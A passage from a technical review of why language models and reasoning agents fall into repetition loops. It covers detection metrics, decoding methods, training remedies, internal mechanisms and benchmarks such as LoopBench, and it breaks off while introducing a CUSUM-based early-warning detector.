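A loop rate depends heavily on the rule used to detect loops. Chen and colleagues applied several rules to one set of Qwen3-8B runs with uncompressed histories. Exact repeats appeared in 28.6% of tasks. A narrower pattern, in which the agent switches to a different argument and straight back, appeared in only 3.3%. Near-duplicate calls appeared in 75.7%. These calls use the same tool with different arguments and either return an identical observation or involve only a small edit. They were more common in tasks the agent solved, so many of them were probably ordinary exploration.

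The rule for counting repeats can even determine whether repetition appears to rise or fall. When the researchers compressed the agent's history, exact repeats rose from 6.6% of its actions to 24.8%, while near-duplicates fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Someone who measured only near-duplicates would conclude that compression made the agent less repetitive.

Comparisons between models depend just as much on how repetition is measured. Of the two models in the cybersecurity tests, one repeated a call three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts and the other in 12.4%, a ratio of a little over two. When repetition was measured by the similarity of their reasoning, the rates were 55.3% and 3.6%, a ratio of about fifteen.

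Changing the thresholds of a single rule can reverse which model appears to loop more. With the standard threshold of Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B was flagged for looping in 30% of its responses and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in 49%. When the researchers instead flagged any response in which a 10-gram appeared ten times, the rates were 84% and 74%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. Smaller changes, such as using sequences of 20 or 40 units, barely affected the rates.

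A longer run also has more chances to contain a repeat. If each step independently had a 2% chance of being a repeat, 18% of ten-step runs would contain at least one, compared with 87% of hundred-step runs. Real steps are not independent, but Chen and colleagues did find loops more often in longer runs. Among Qwen3-8B's runs with compressed histories, loops appeared in 33.2% of those with 6 to 10 steps and 69.1% of those with 11 to 20. A benchmark with longer tasks could therefore report a higher loop rate even if the agent is no more likely to repeat itself at any given step.

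Finally, researchers have to decide which steps to compare. When Chen and colleagues compared each call with everything earlier in the log, the loop rate for all of those compressed runs was 57.3%. It was 25.2% when they counted only repeats of calls still in the model's context window. They also tested a filter that blocked repeated calls. With the filter on, the loop rate was 5.7% when they counted only the calls that ran, and 46.7% when they also counted the blocked ones.

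## Why language models repeat text

All of these rules flag a loop after it has formed. The way a loop forms is easiest to see in a model that only writes text, because no tool output can interrupt it. Even a model that predicts human writing well produces repetitive or bland text, a failure researchers call neural text degeneration.

### How greedy and beam search get stuck

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gave the problem its name. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They produced 5,000 passages and compared several ways of choosing tokens.

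The decoding methods included greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible token, and retains the most probable results. When the prompt described English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search began a sentence about the researchers behind the discovery and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. It did this even though it searches for a text that is probable as a whole, which might be expected to produce better writing than greedy decoding does.

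Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 12.38 corresponds to a mean probability of about 8%, and a perplexity of 1.5 to about 67%.

| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
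|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Human writers often choose words that a language model assigns a low probability. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable text is not the most humanlike. That would explain why greedy decoding produces bland text, but not why the text repeats, since predictable text need not be repetitive.

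"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes the loops to a feedback effect. The researchers repeated a phrase several times in the model's context and measured the probability of the next copy. It rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length, including phrases sampled at random. Later researchers named this effect self-reinforcement. Once another copy is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding always chooses it, which makes the following copy even more probable.

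The model may not stop by itself either. Greedy decoding ends a text only if the end marker becomes the most probable token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proved that a decoding method that excludes some tokens at each step can run forever, even when sampling from the model's full distribution would always end.

### Nucleus sampling

Sampling from all tokens almost eliminated loops, but the text was often incoherent. Tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would make poor continuations, and their small probabilities add up. If these tokens have a combined probability of 5% at each step, the chance of avoiding them for 200 steps is less than one in 28,000.

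Nucleus sampling, the remedy that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, removes this tail before drawing. It takes the smallest set of tokens *V*_p whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold *p*, and rescales them so that they sum to one:

P′(x) = P(x) / Σ_{y in V_p} P(y) for tokens in V_p, and 0 for all others

In the earlier example, the continuations of "The test run ended with an" had probabilities of about 67% for "error", 24% for "exception" and 9% for "empty". With *p* = 0.9, the software keeps "error" and "exception", since their combined probability is about 91%, and discards "empty". It then draws "error" with a probability of 73% or "exception" with a probability of 27%. The number of tokens kept grows with the number of plausible continuations, whereas a fixed list of the top 40 tokens is too short in some places and too long in others.

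Holtzman and colleagues justified the method by its results. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for it. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), they proved that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is possible in real text.

Nucleus sampling prevents loops better than it ends them. If self-reinforcement raises the probability of the next token in a repeated phrase above 95%, a nucleus with *p* = 0.95 contains only that token, so the method makes the same choice as greedy decoding. Random sampling therefore offers less protection once an agent's history contains many copies of a message.

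According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, greedy decoding is still widely used, for example in Google's evaluations of Gemini, and still tends to produce repetitive text. Developers often prefer it because it makes results easier to reproduce.

### A score for repetition and a penalty in training

The loop test above gives a yes or no answer. For a graded score, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used the share of word sequences in a text that are duplicates. For sequences of *n* words (*n*-grams), the score is

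seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

With *n* = 4, the eleven-word text "I ran the tests again and I ran the tests again" contains eight 4-grams. "I ran the tests" and "ran the tests again" each occur twice, so there are six different 4-grams and the score is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. If the same six-word cycle continued for 100 words, there would be 97 4-grams but still only six different ones, and the score would be 0.94.

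Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They gave it 50-word passages from articles it had not seen and had it write the next 100 words. With greedy decoding, its continuations had an average seq-rep-4 of 0.442, compared with 0.006 for the human continuations.

They blamed the training objective. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the word that actually comes next, but it doesn't specifically discourage repetition. Their alternative, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for a set *C* of unwanted words:

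loss = −log p(correct word) − α · Σ_{c in C} log(1 − p(c))

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms and α = 1, an unwanted word with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30. In the first stage, *C* contains every earlier word in the passage except the correct next one. In the second stage, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty applies to words that belong to a repeated sequence.

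The first stage reduced seq-rep-4 from 0.442 to 0.283, and the second, which took only 1,500 training updates, reduced it to 0.058. In blind comparisons where both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the fully trained model's text to the original model's in 82% of cases. When the original model used nucleus sampling, crowdworkers did not clearly prefer the fully trained model's text, but a smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 83% of cases.

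A penalty on repetition would reduce repetition whatever its cause, so these results alone do not show that the objective causes it. Welleck and colleagues also found that when the original model predicted the next word of human-written text, 62% of its top choices had already appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 49% of the words that actually came next. The model was therefore biased toward earlier words even when the preceding text included none of its own output.

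### Words that many others lead to

A different explanation puts the blame on language itself. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, analyzed a simplified model that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. They defined the inflow of a word *w* as the sum, over every word *v* in the vocabulary, of the probability that *w* follows *v*:

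inflow(w) = Σ_v P(w | v)

A word has a high inflow if many other words often lead to it. For example, "because", "instead" and "front" are often followed by "of". Once a high-inflow word appears, it is likely to appear again soon, and each time the text may continue the same way as before. Under greedy decoding, this simplified model loops as soon as any word recurs, because every word has exactly one successor.

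To reduce the inflow, Fu and colleagues merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary items and retrained the model. On Wikipedia text, repeated passages made up 92% of the output from greedy decoding, 37% with nucleus sampling and 29% with the merged vocabulary. In machine translation, the figure for greedy decoding was only about 5%. A translation has to follow its source, which leaves the model less freedom to return to earlier text.

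The simplified model can't produce self-reinforcement because each word depends only on the previous one. "Oranges" is exactly as probable after "love" in the tenth copy of "I love oranges" as in the first. Fu and colleagues extended their result to models that read more context, but they assumed that the extra context adds only small random deviations, and the steady rise in probability that Holtzman and colleagues measured is not random.

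### One copy makes the next more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how a word's probability rises as the text containing it is repeated. They took 1,000 sentences each from books and Wikipedia, plus 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each up to 100 times in the context of a model trained on Wikitext-103. They compared each word's probability in the later copies with its probability in the first.

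A single earlier copy raised the probability in more than 90% of cases for all three kinds of text. The researchers also counted how often the repeated word became the model's top choice, because a rise from one in a million to two in a million would not cause a loop. That share grew with the number of copies too, until it leveled off. Sentences that were probable from the start reached a high level after fewer copies.

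Greedy decoding is so prone to loops because it writes highly probable sentences, which need to be repeated only a few times before they dominate the text that follows. Sampling helps because it tends to produce less probable sentences and does not always choose to repeat them, even when repetition is the most probable continuation.

Their remedy, DITTO, trains a model on artificial loops. The researchers took a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and penalized the model unless the probability of each word fell from one copy to the next. If *P*_n is the probability of a word in copy *n*, the loss for that word is

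loss = −log(1 − |P_n − λ · P_{n−1}|)

This is smallest when *P*_n equals λ times *P*_{n−1}. With λ = 0.5, a word with a probability of 80% in one copy should have 40% in the next.

With greedy decoding, DITTO cut the share of duplicate 4-grams from 44% to 22% and the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. The model also became slightly better at predicting human text. Unlikelihood training reduced duplicate 4-grams further, to 7.6%, but its output often had little to do with the prompt, and human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. Unlikelihood training also made loops rarer without removing the feedback. When Xu and colleagues repeated sentences in the context of a model trained this way, the probabilities of those sentences still rose.

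These experiments show how a loop continues, but not why a model develops the tendency to repeat. Only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the previous sentence, so the model could hardly have learned sentence loops by imitation.

### Repetition in the training text

Models could still have learned to copy from shorter repetitions, which are common in human writing. An article about generals will use the word "generals" many times. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues sorted the texts in each of five collections by their share of duplicate word pairs, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training text.

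Repetitive texts may differ from others in subject or style, so the researchers also ran an experiment on complete collections. During training, they hid a random 60% of repeated phrases from the model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that draws on earlier words. The model still had to predict these phrases but could not use their other occurrences as a guide. For comparison, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words from another model.

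| Training on Wikitext-103 | Duplicate word pairs | Duplicate 4-grams | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 2.1% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | 0.3% | n/a |

Hiding repeated phrases during training, a method called repetition dropout, reduced repetition much more than hiding random words did. The model was still trained with the ordinary objective, so that objective does not produce loops by itself. Repetition dropout also raised perplexity, meaning that the model became worse at predicting human text. Copying earlier words is evidently useful, and Li and colleagues found that it helps most with words tied to a text's subject.

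They argue that the competing remedies also work by discouraging learning from repetition. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repeated had nearly the same effect as merging all high-inflow pairs, though it changed about a quarter as many words. Merging an equal number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. This is good evidence that inflow is not an independent cause.

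The argument is weaker for methods that penalize earlier words. Li and colleagues tested one called ScaleGrad, which reduced duplicate word pairs from 47% to 12%. Restricting it to repeated words gave 18%, and restricting it to the same number of random earlier words gave 23%. The random version achieved most of the reduction, so something besides penalizing repetition must contribute.

Repetition dropout also doesn't settle whether the cause lies in the data or in the network, because it kept the training text the same and changed how the network could use it. The result shows that models loop because they learn to reuse earlier text, but it doesn't show which networks learn this most strongly, or why.

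### Mechanisms inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a trained network that copy text. One candidate is the induction head, a component of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Crater" followed "South" earlier, an induction head makes "Crater" more probable after the next "South". This lets a model reuse a name or format from its prompt, and the same operation can continue a loop.

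Individual units of the network also contribute to repetition. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) identified units that became much more active after a text began to repeat. Switching these units off lowered the probability of repeated tokens, and switching them on raised it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work which found that such units often amplify the signal from induction heads. It also describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other components.

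Larger models may be less sensitive to these mechanisms. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) artificially activated internal patterns associated with repetition in three models. GPT-2 small became more repetitive than Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Identical loops can also have different internal causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, collected loops that arose after ordinary sentences in Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. They then provoked the same loops by giving the model two copies of the repeated text. In the ordinary loops, the model gave the repeated words a high probability from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. In the provoked loops, the probability began low and rose sharply, and a few heads contributed most of the effect. Two heads were active in both cases,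 but in the ordinary loops they peaked only after the text had repeated twice.

This suggests that a loop can start for some other reason and then continue through the copying mechanism once there is text to copy. The cause of a loop also affects how well remedies work. When Mahaut and Franzon switched to nucleus sampling, ordinary loops often changed into different loops, while provoked loops tended to continue with the same words. Sampling helped less when the prompt already contained more copies.

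### What remains undecided between data and network

If repetition in the training text fully explained why models repeat themselves, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested something close to this in 17 existing models. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens. For each pair, the test added the model's most probable next token, dropped the oldest of the three, and continued with the remaining two. Some runs end at a fixed point, where the model produces the same token forever.

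Several of the models were trained on the same large text collection, the Pile. With Pythia-160M, 43% of the paths ended at a fixed point, compared with only 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size and broadly similar design. Across sizes, the share was at least 36% in four Pythia models and at most 5% in three GPT-Neo models. Removing near-duplicate documents from the training text hardly changed the result for Pythia-410M.

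In all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models, the paths most often led to the token for a new line. The Pythia models then produced new lines forever, while the GPT-Neo models nearly always went on to produce other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text influences where a path goes, and that some unidentified property of the network determines whether it stays there.

Models of similar size trained on the same text can therefore still differ in this behavior. But the test does not refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training conditions and measured the effect. The 17 models differ in many uncontrolled ways, including their training schedules and how they divide text into tokens. Among the models trained on the Pile, only the Pythia family showed the fixed points, so the contrast depends heavily on one family. A two-token prompt is also very unusual. Adding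 nine tokens of context changed the results across most of their range, and nobody has established how those results relate to repetition in ordinary text.

The two explanations may also describe successive stages of one process. Vera Zúñiga cites Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), who found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction heads form. In that case, the data would lead the network to develop a copying mechanism, which would then produce the loops. Nobody has yet shown why two networks trained on the same data can differ so much in their tendency to repeat text.

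### Why a deterministic generator must eventually cycle

One result about loops needs no experiment. In an analysis of language models based on control theory, Pakniyat (2026) shows that a model with greedy decoding and a finite sliding context must eventually cycle if it keeps generating. The argument has three steps:

1. The model reads at most *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*. When its context is full, each new token pushes out the oldest, so there are at most *V*^T full contexts.
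2. Under greedy decoding, each context has exactly one successor.
3. A run longer than *V*^T steps must reach some full context twice. After the second visit, the model produces the same tokens as after the first, and does so forever.

The result assumes that nothing else changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that greedy decoding is deterministic only if the model's weights, prompt, settings and the computer's numerical behavior all stay fixed. The second step fails if the model uses random sampling or a tool returns new information, so the result doesn't directly apply to most agents.

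The result is also useless for predicting the loops that people observe. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024, which allows about 10^4,814 full contexts, and the result guarantees a cycle only within that many tokens. Even if the next token for each context were chosen at random and fixed in advance, the first repeated context would typically take about the square root of that number, or 10^2,407 tokens, but GPT-2 looped within 200.

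At 200 tokens, moreover, the context is still growing with every token, so no context has occurred twice and the argument does not yet apply. A short loop forms because very different contexts all lead to the same next phrase, and this depends on what the model has learned. The bound is useful only when the context is very short. In the simplified model of Fu and colleagues, the context is one word, so with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a greedy text must start to cycle within 10,001 words.

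### Larger models and instruction tuning

People who use current chatbots rarely see them get stuck repeating a sentence until the output ends, partly because models have grown larger. Li and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models and found that repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters. Beyond that the gains shrank, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Mahaut and Franzon saw a similar plateau in Pythia models. Greedy decoding led to loops after 99% of prompts in the smallest model they tested, 82% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

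These were base models, which have learned only to continue text. Chatbots undergo instruction tuning, a further round of training on examples of requests and good answers. Li and colleagues tested this step with Llama 2 7B. Without it, 48% of word pairs in the model's output were duplicates. Tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced that to 15%. But tuning on a set that the researchers built from Wikipedia text, which had about twice as much repetition as Alpaca, raised it to 54%. The two sets differ in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole gap, but clearly not all instruction tuning prevents loops.

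Models that repeat less may invent more. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list 25 items in categories that had at most 15, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. Small models filled the remaining places by repeating earlier items, while larger models tended to invent new ones. Longer training and instruction tuning generally caused the same shift. For questions about people who did not exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Random sampling also reduced repetition but increased invention. An invented item contains new words, so a check for repetition will miss it even though the list is no closer to being correct.

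The stronger models still showed the old behavior. Within a single long answer, they tended to give correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues interpret repetition as a fallback that models use when they lack the knowledge to continue. This is compatible with the high probabilities that Mahaut and Franzon measured at the start of ordinary loops, because a model may have no good continuation and still assign a very high probability to a copy. A high probability is therefore poor evidence that the model has something useful to add.

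Loops also remain a practical problem in small models with specialized jobs. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied models that transcribe scanned documents. When one of these models loops, it usually keeps writing until it reaches its token limit, and other requests on the same computer slow down as well. In some tests, one looping request nearly doubled the computing time and cost of a group of requests. The researchers trained their models on pairs of answers in which a looping transcription was the one to avoid. This reduced the loop rate by up to 88%, and their two final models looped on 0.4% and 0.2% of the benchmark's documents.

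Such low rates apply to tasks with fairly short outputs and a source to follow. Looping has become more common again in reasoning models, which may write many thousands of tokens before they answer.

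## Loops in chains of reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Others use distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate chains written by a stronger teacher model. In the resulting chains, the model often restates the question, rechecks a step, or drops an approach and starts again. Pipis and colleagues argue that this makes loops more likely, since the model has learned to return to earlier points. In their tests, the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and a Qwen mathematics model looped very little, but their reasoning counterparts looped a lot. Two other instruction-tuned models did loop, though less often than their reasoning counterparts.

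### Why length looks like effort

Rechecking a step is often good reasoning, so someone watching the text grow can mistake a loop for careful work. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, found that recurring phrases could cover more than 60% of a chain even when it reached the right answer.

Output length mostly reflects how hard the problem is. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Depending on the model, average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens at the easiest level to 20,000–61,000 at the hardest. Between those levels, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% and Kimi K2's from 77.1% to about 1%. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level and used the fewest tokens, while Kimi K2 consistently used the most.

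Extra reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, according to work by Zhou and colleagues cited in *Know When to Stop* (2026). The model abandoned its approach more often as a chain grew longer. The paper also cites Long and colleagues, who found that models spend much of their reasoning on checks that rarely catch an error. Suppressing those checks saved 20.3% of the tokens.

A model processes each token through a series of layers, and its prediction may settle early or keep changing until the deeper layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring the share of tokens whose predictions settle late, as an alternative to measuring length. Choosing among several answers by this share worked at least as well as a standard consensus method, with half the computation.

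### Loops on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. For each of the 60 problems, they collected 20 responses from each model at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. Responses could run to 30,000 tokens, and they applied no penalty for repetition. They counted loops with the 30-gram rule described earlier.

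All nine models looped at low temperatures. These are the rates for six of them at a temperature of zero:

| Model | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The gap between 30% and 4% therefore suggests that errors in learning are a major cause. The effect of difficulty also supports this explanation, as OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems, compared with 13% for the 20 easiest.

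The two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

The researchers returned to the letter-pairing problem described earlier to test whether the text before a loop makes the loop unavoidable. They cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's chain just before its final loop and had the student and the teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five continuations and the teacher in none. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's 50.

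The teacher did not always avoid the loop. In the problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student had already repeated itself several times before it reached its final loop. When the teacher took over at that point, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. A repetitive history can apparently cause a model to loop when it would not have done so on its own.

### Hedging between steps that look alike

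A student can learn to loop from a teacher that usually moves forward. Suppose that, at a certain kind of decision, the teacher goes back with probability *p*, for example by restating the question, and otherwise takes the correct next step. That step is one of *n* candidates, each correct in an equal share of problems.

Going back is easy to learn because it is the same action every time. Now suppose that the student can't tell which of the *n* candidates is correct in a given problem. It has to assign the same probabilities in all of them: *q*_0 to going back and *q*_1 to *q*_n to the candidates. Its average training loss is

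loss = −p · log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) · Σ_i log q_i

Training looks for the probabilities that minimize this loss while adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't reduce the loss. This requires the ratio of each option's weight in the formula to its probability to be the same:

p / q_0 = ((1 − p)/n) / q_i

The weights already add up to 1, so the solution is *q*_0 = *p* and *q*_i = (1 − *p*)/*n*. The student learns the correct probability of going back but divides the probability of going forward equally among the candidates.

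With *p* = 0.3 and five candidates, including the correct one, each candidate gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. The student still assigns a total probability of 70% to going forward, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is going back, at 0.30. The student goes back, reaches the same decision and goes back again. The teacher would have moved forward because it assigns 0.7 to the correct step. At this value of *p*, three candidates are enough to cause the loop, since each gets 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

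Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small network (about 85 million parameters) to navigate artificial maps. Each map had a starting point that led to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. The training routes moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the network often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

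When the researchers shortened the branches, the correct one became easier to learn, and the looping stopped. Shrinking the network brought the looping back. On a version of the short maps, the full 12-layer network never looped under greedy decoding, while a two-layer network returned from the junction to the start about 10 times per map and a one-layer network about 53 times. This may explain why the smaller models looped more on contest problems.

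### Errors that persist over time

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the map task, each training route followed a randomly chosen branch to its end and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 20% at every visit to the junction. The trained network's probabilities were off by a few percentage points, which would do little harm if the errors changed from visit to visit.

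But the errors persisted, and the most probable choice was the same in 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a consistent choice, so the network visited the preferred branch an average of 12 times per map and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. The contest solution that restarted and repeated the same mistake followed a similar pattern.

Self-reinforcement could also produce this result, since each visit to a branch adds another example of that choice to the context. However, the network's second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. At least part of the preference must therefore come from training.

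A small change to the training routes removed these loops. The researchers made each branch 10 percentage points less likely once a route had visited it. The network then never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

Self-reinforcement can still make a loop harder to leave. In the earlier task with the hard choice at the junction, the researchers replaced about one in a thousand training routes with an endless loop. Once the trained network had gone back enough times, it became almost certain to go back again.

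### What a higher temperature leaves unfixed

Looping on the contest problems largely disappeared when the researchers ran the reasoning models at a fairly high temperature, as developers usually recommend. Whether this solves the underlying problem depends on how large the learning errors are.

When the errors were small and persistent, random sampling at a temperature of 1 was enough to bring the network's average route to 29.6 moves, about the same as a perfect learner's 29.9. In a version of the hedging task whose training routes also explored wrong branches, the network averaged 67.4 moves, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It no longer got badly stuck, but it still gave the correct branch too little probability and needed many more attempts to find it. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer solutions than their teacher at high temperatures. Raising the temperature can thus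 replace an obvious loop with varied text that is far too long, which a check for repetition will miss.

Sampling also works less well once a loop is under way, because nucleus sampling can leave the repeated token as the only choice. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated passages up to 200 times in the contexts of 11 open models. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages became locked, meaning that the repeated token was the only choice at every position in the next copy. None became locked when the models sampled from all tokens. Lowering the temperature makes locking easier. At 0.7, a token with a probability of only 82% before temperature scaling can fill the nucleus by itself.

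A loop can last a long time without being locked. Its chance of continuing is the product of the probabilities of every token in the copies that follow. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a 99.9% chance of continuing the loop, the chance of one more copy is about 98%, and the chance of 100 more is about 14%. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B wrote structured text, such as tables and lists, at a temperature of 0.6. It looped until the length limit in 59 of 360 outputs with its usual settings, and in 53 when it could sample from all tokens.

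Penalizing repetition directly can lower accuracy in mathematics, where a derivation has to reuse its expressions. DRY, a popular penalty on continuing an exact repeat, lowered accuracy on two sets of math problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Chen and Wang replaced it with a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred. Accuracy stayed at its usual level, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped until the limit. The penalty acts on exact wording, so it would not stop a model from restating an idea in new words.

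### Problems chosen to cause loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems likely to cause loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations, such as dividing two numbers to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require keeping track of many conditions, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying.

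The researchers distinguished two kinds of loops. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, it repeats one or more sentences. The table shows how often each occurred, with open models at a temperature of 0.6 and closed ones at their default settings:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
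| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 17.9% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking mode | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |
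| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models. These rates were measured under unusual stress. On the 2025 AIME problems, with the same settings, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 6.7% of its responses, and Gemini and Claude did not loop.

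Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. The researchers say they limited calculations to 500 digits so that any longer repetition would be an error, but one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response has 700 zeros after the decimal point. If a model writes one digit per token, the rule counts that response as a loop.

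LoopBench also shows that more randomness doesn't help every model. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.6 to 1, the total loop rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 92% to 62% to 19%, but the rate of numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 20% to 28% to 39%. The researchers also changed other sampling settings, so temperature may not explain all of either trend.

### Repeated meaning before repeated words

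In the statement loops that Duan and colleagues examined closely, the model began to repeat its ideas well before it repeated its wording. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They then grouped the sentences into 200 clusters according to how similarly the model represented them.

Shortly before looping, the chains began to cycle through a few clusters of sentences, although the wording still varied. One cluster contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". Either could begin a useful correction, but in these chains the model kept generating sentences like these without finding a new approach.

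The researchers illustrated this pattern with cases from two models. They also compared 50 looping responses with 50 others and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition began. Words that make a chain look thoughtful can therefore be an early sign that the model is stuck.

### An early warning from hidden states

To catch statement loops before the wording repeats, Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states. It gives each sentence *i* a score *x*_i, which is higher when the hidden state resembles those found inside loops. A single high score is weak evidence, so they combined the scores with the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, a standard technique for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements:

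S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

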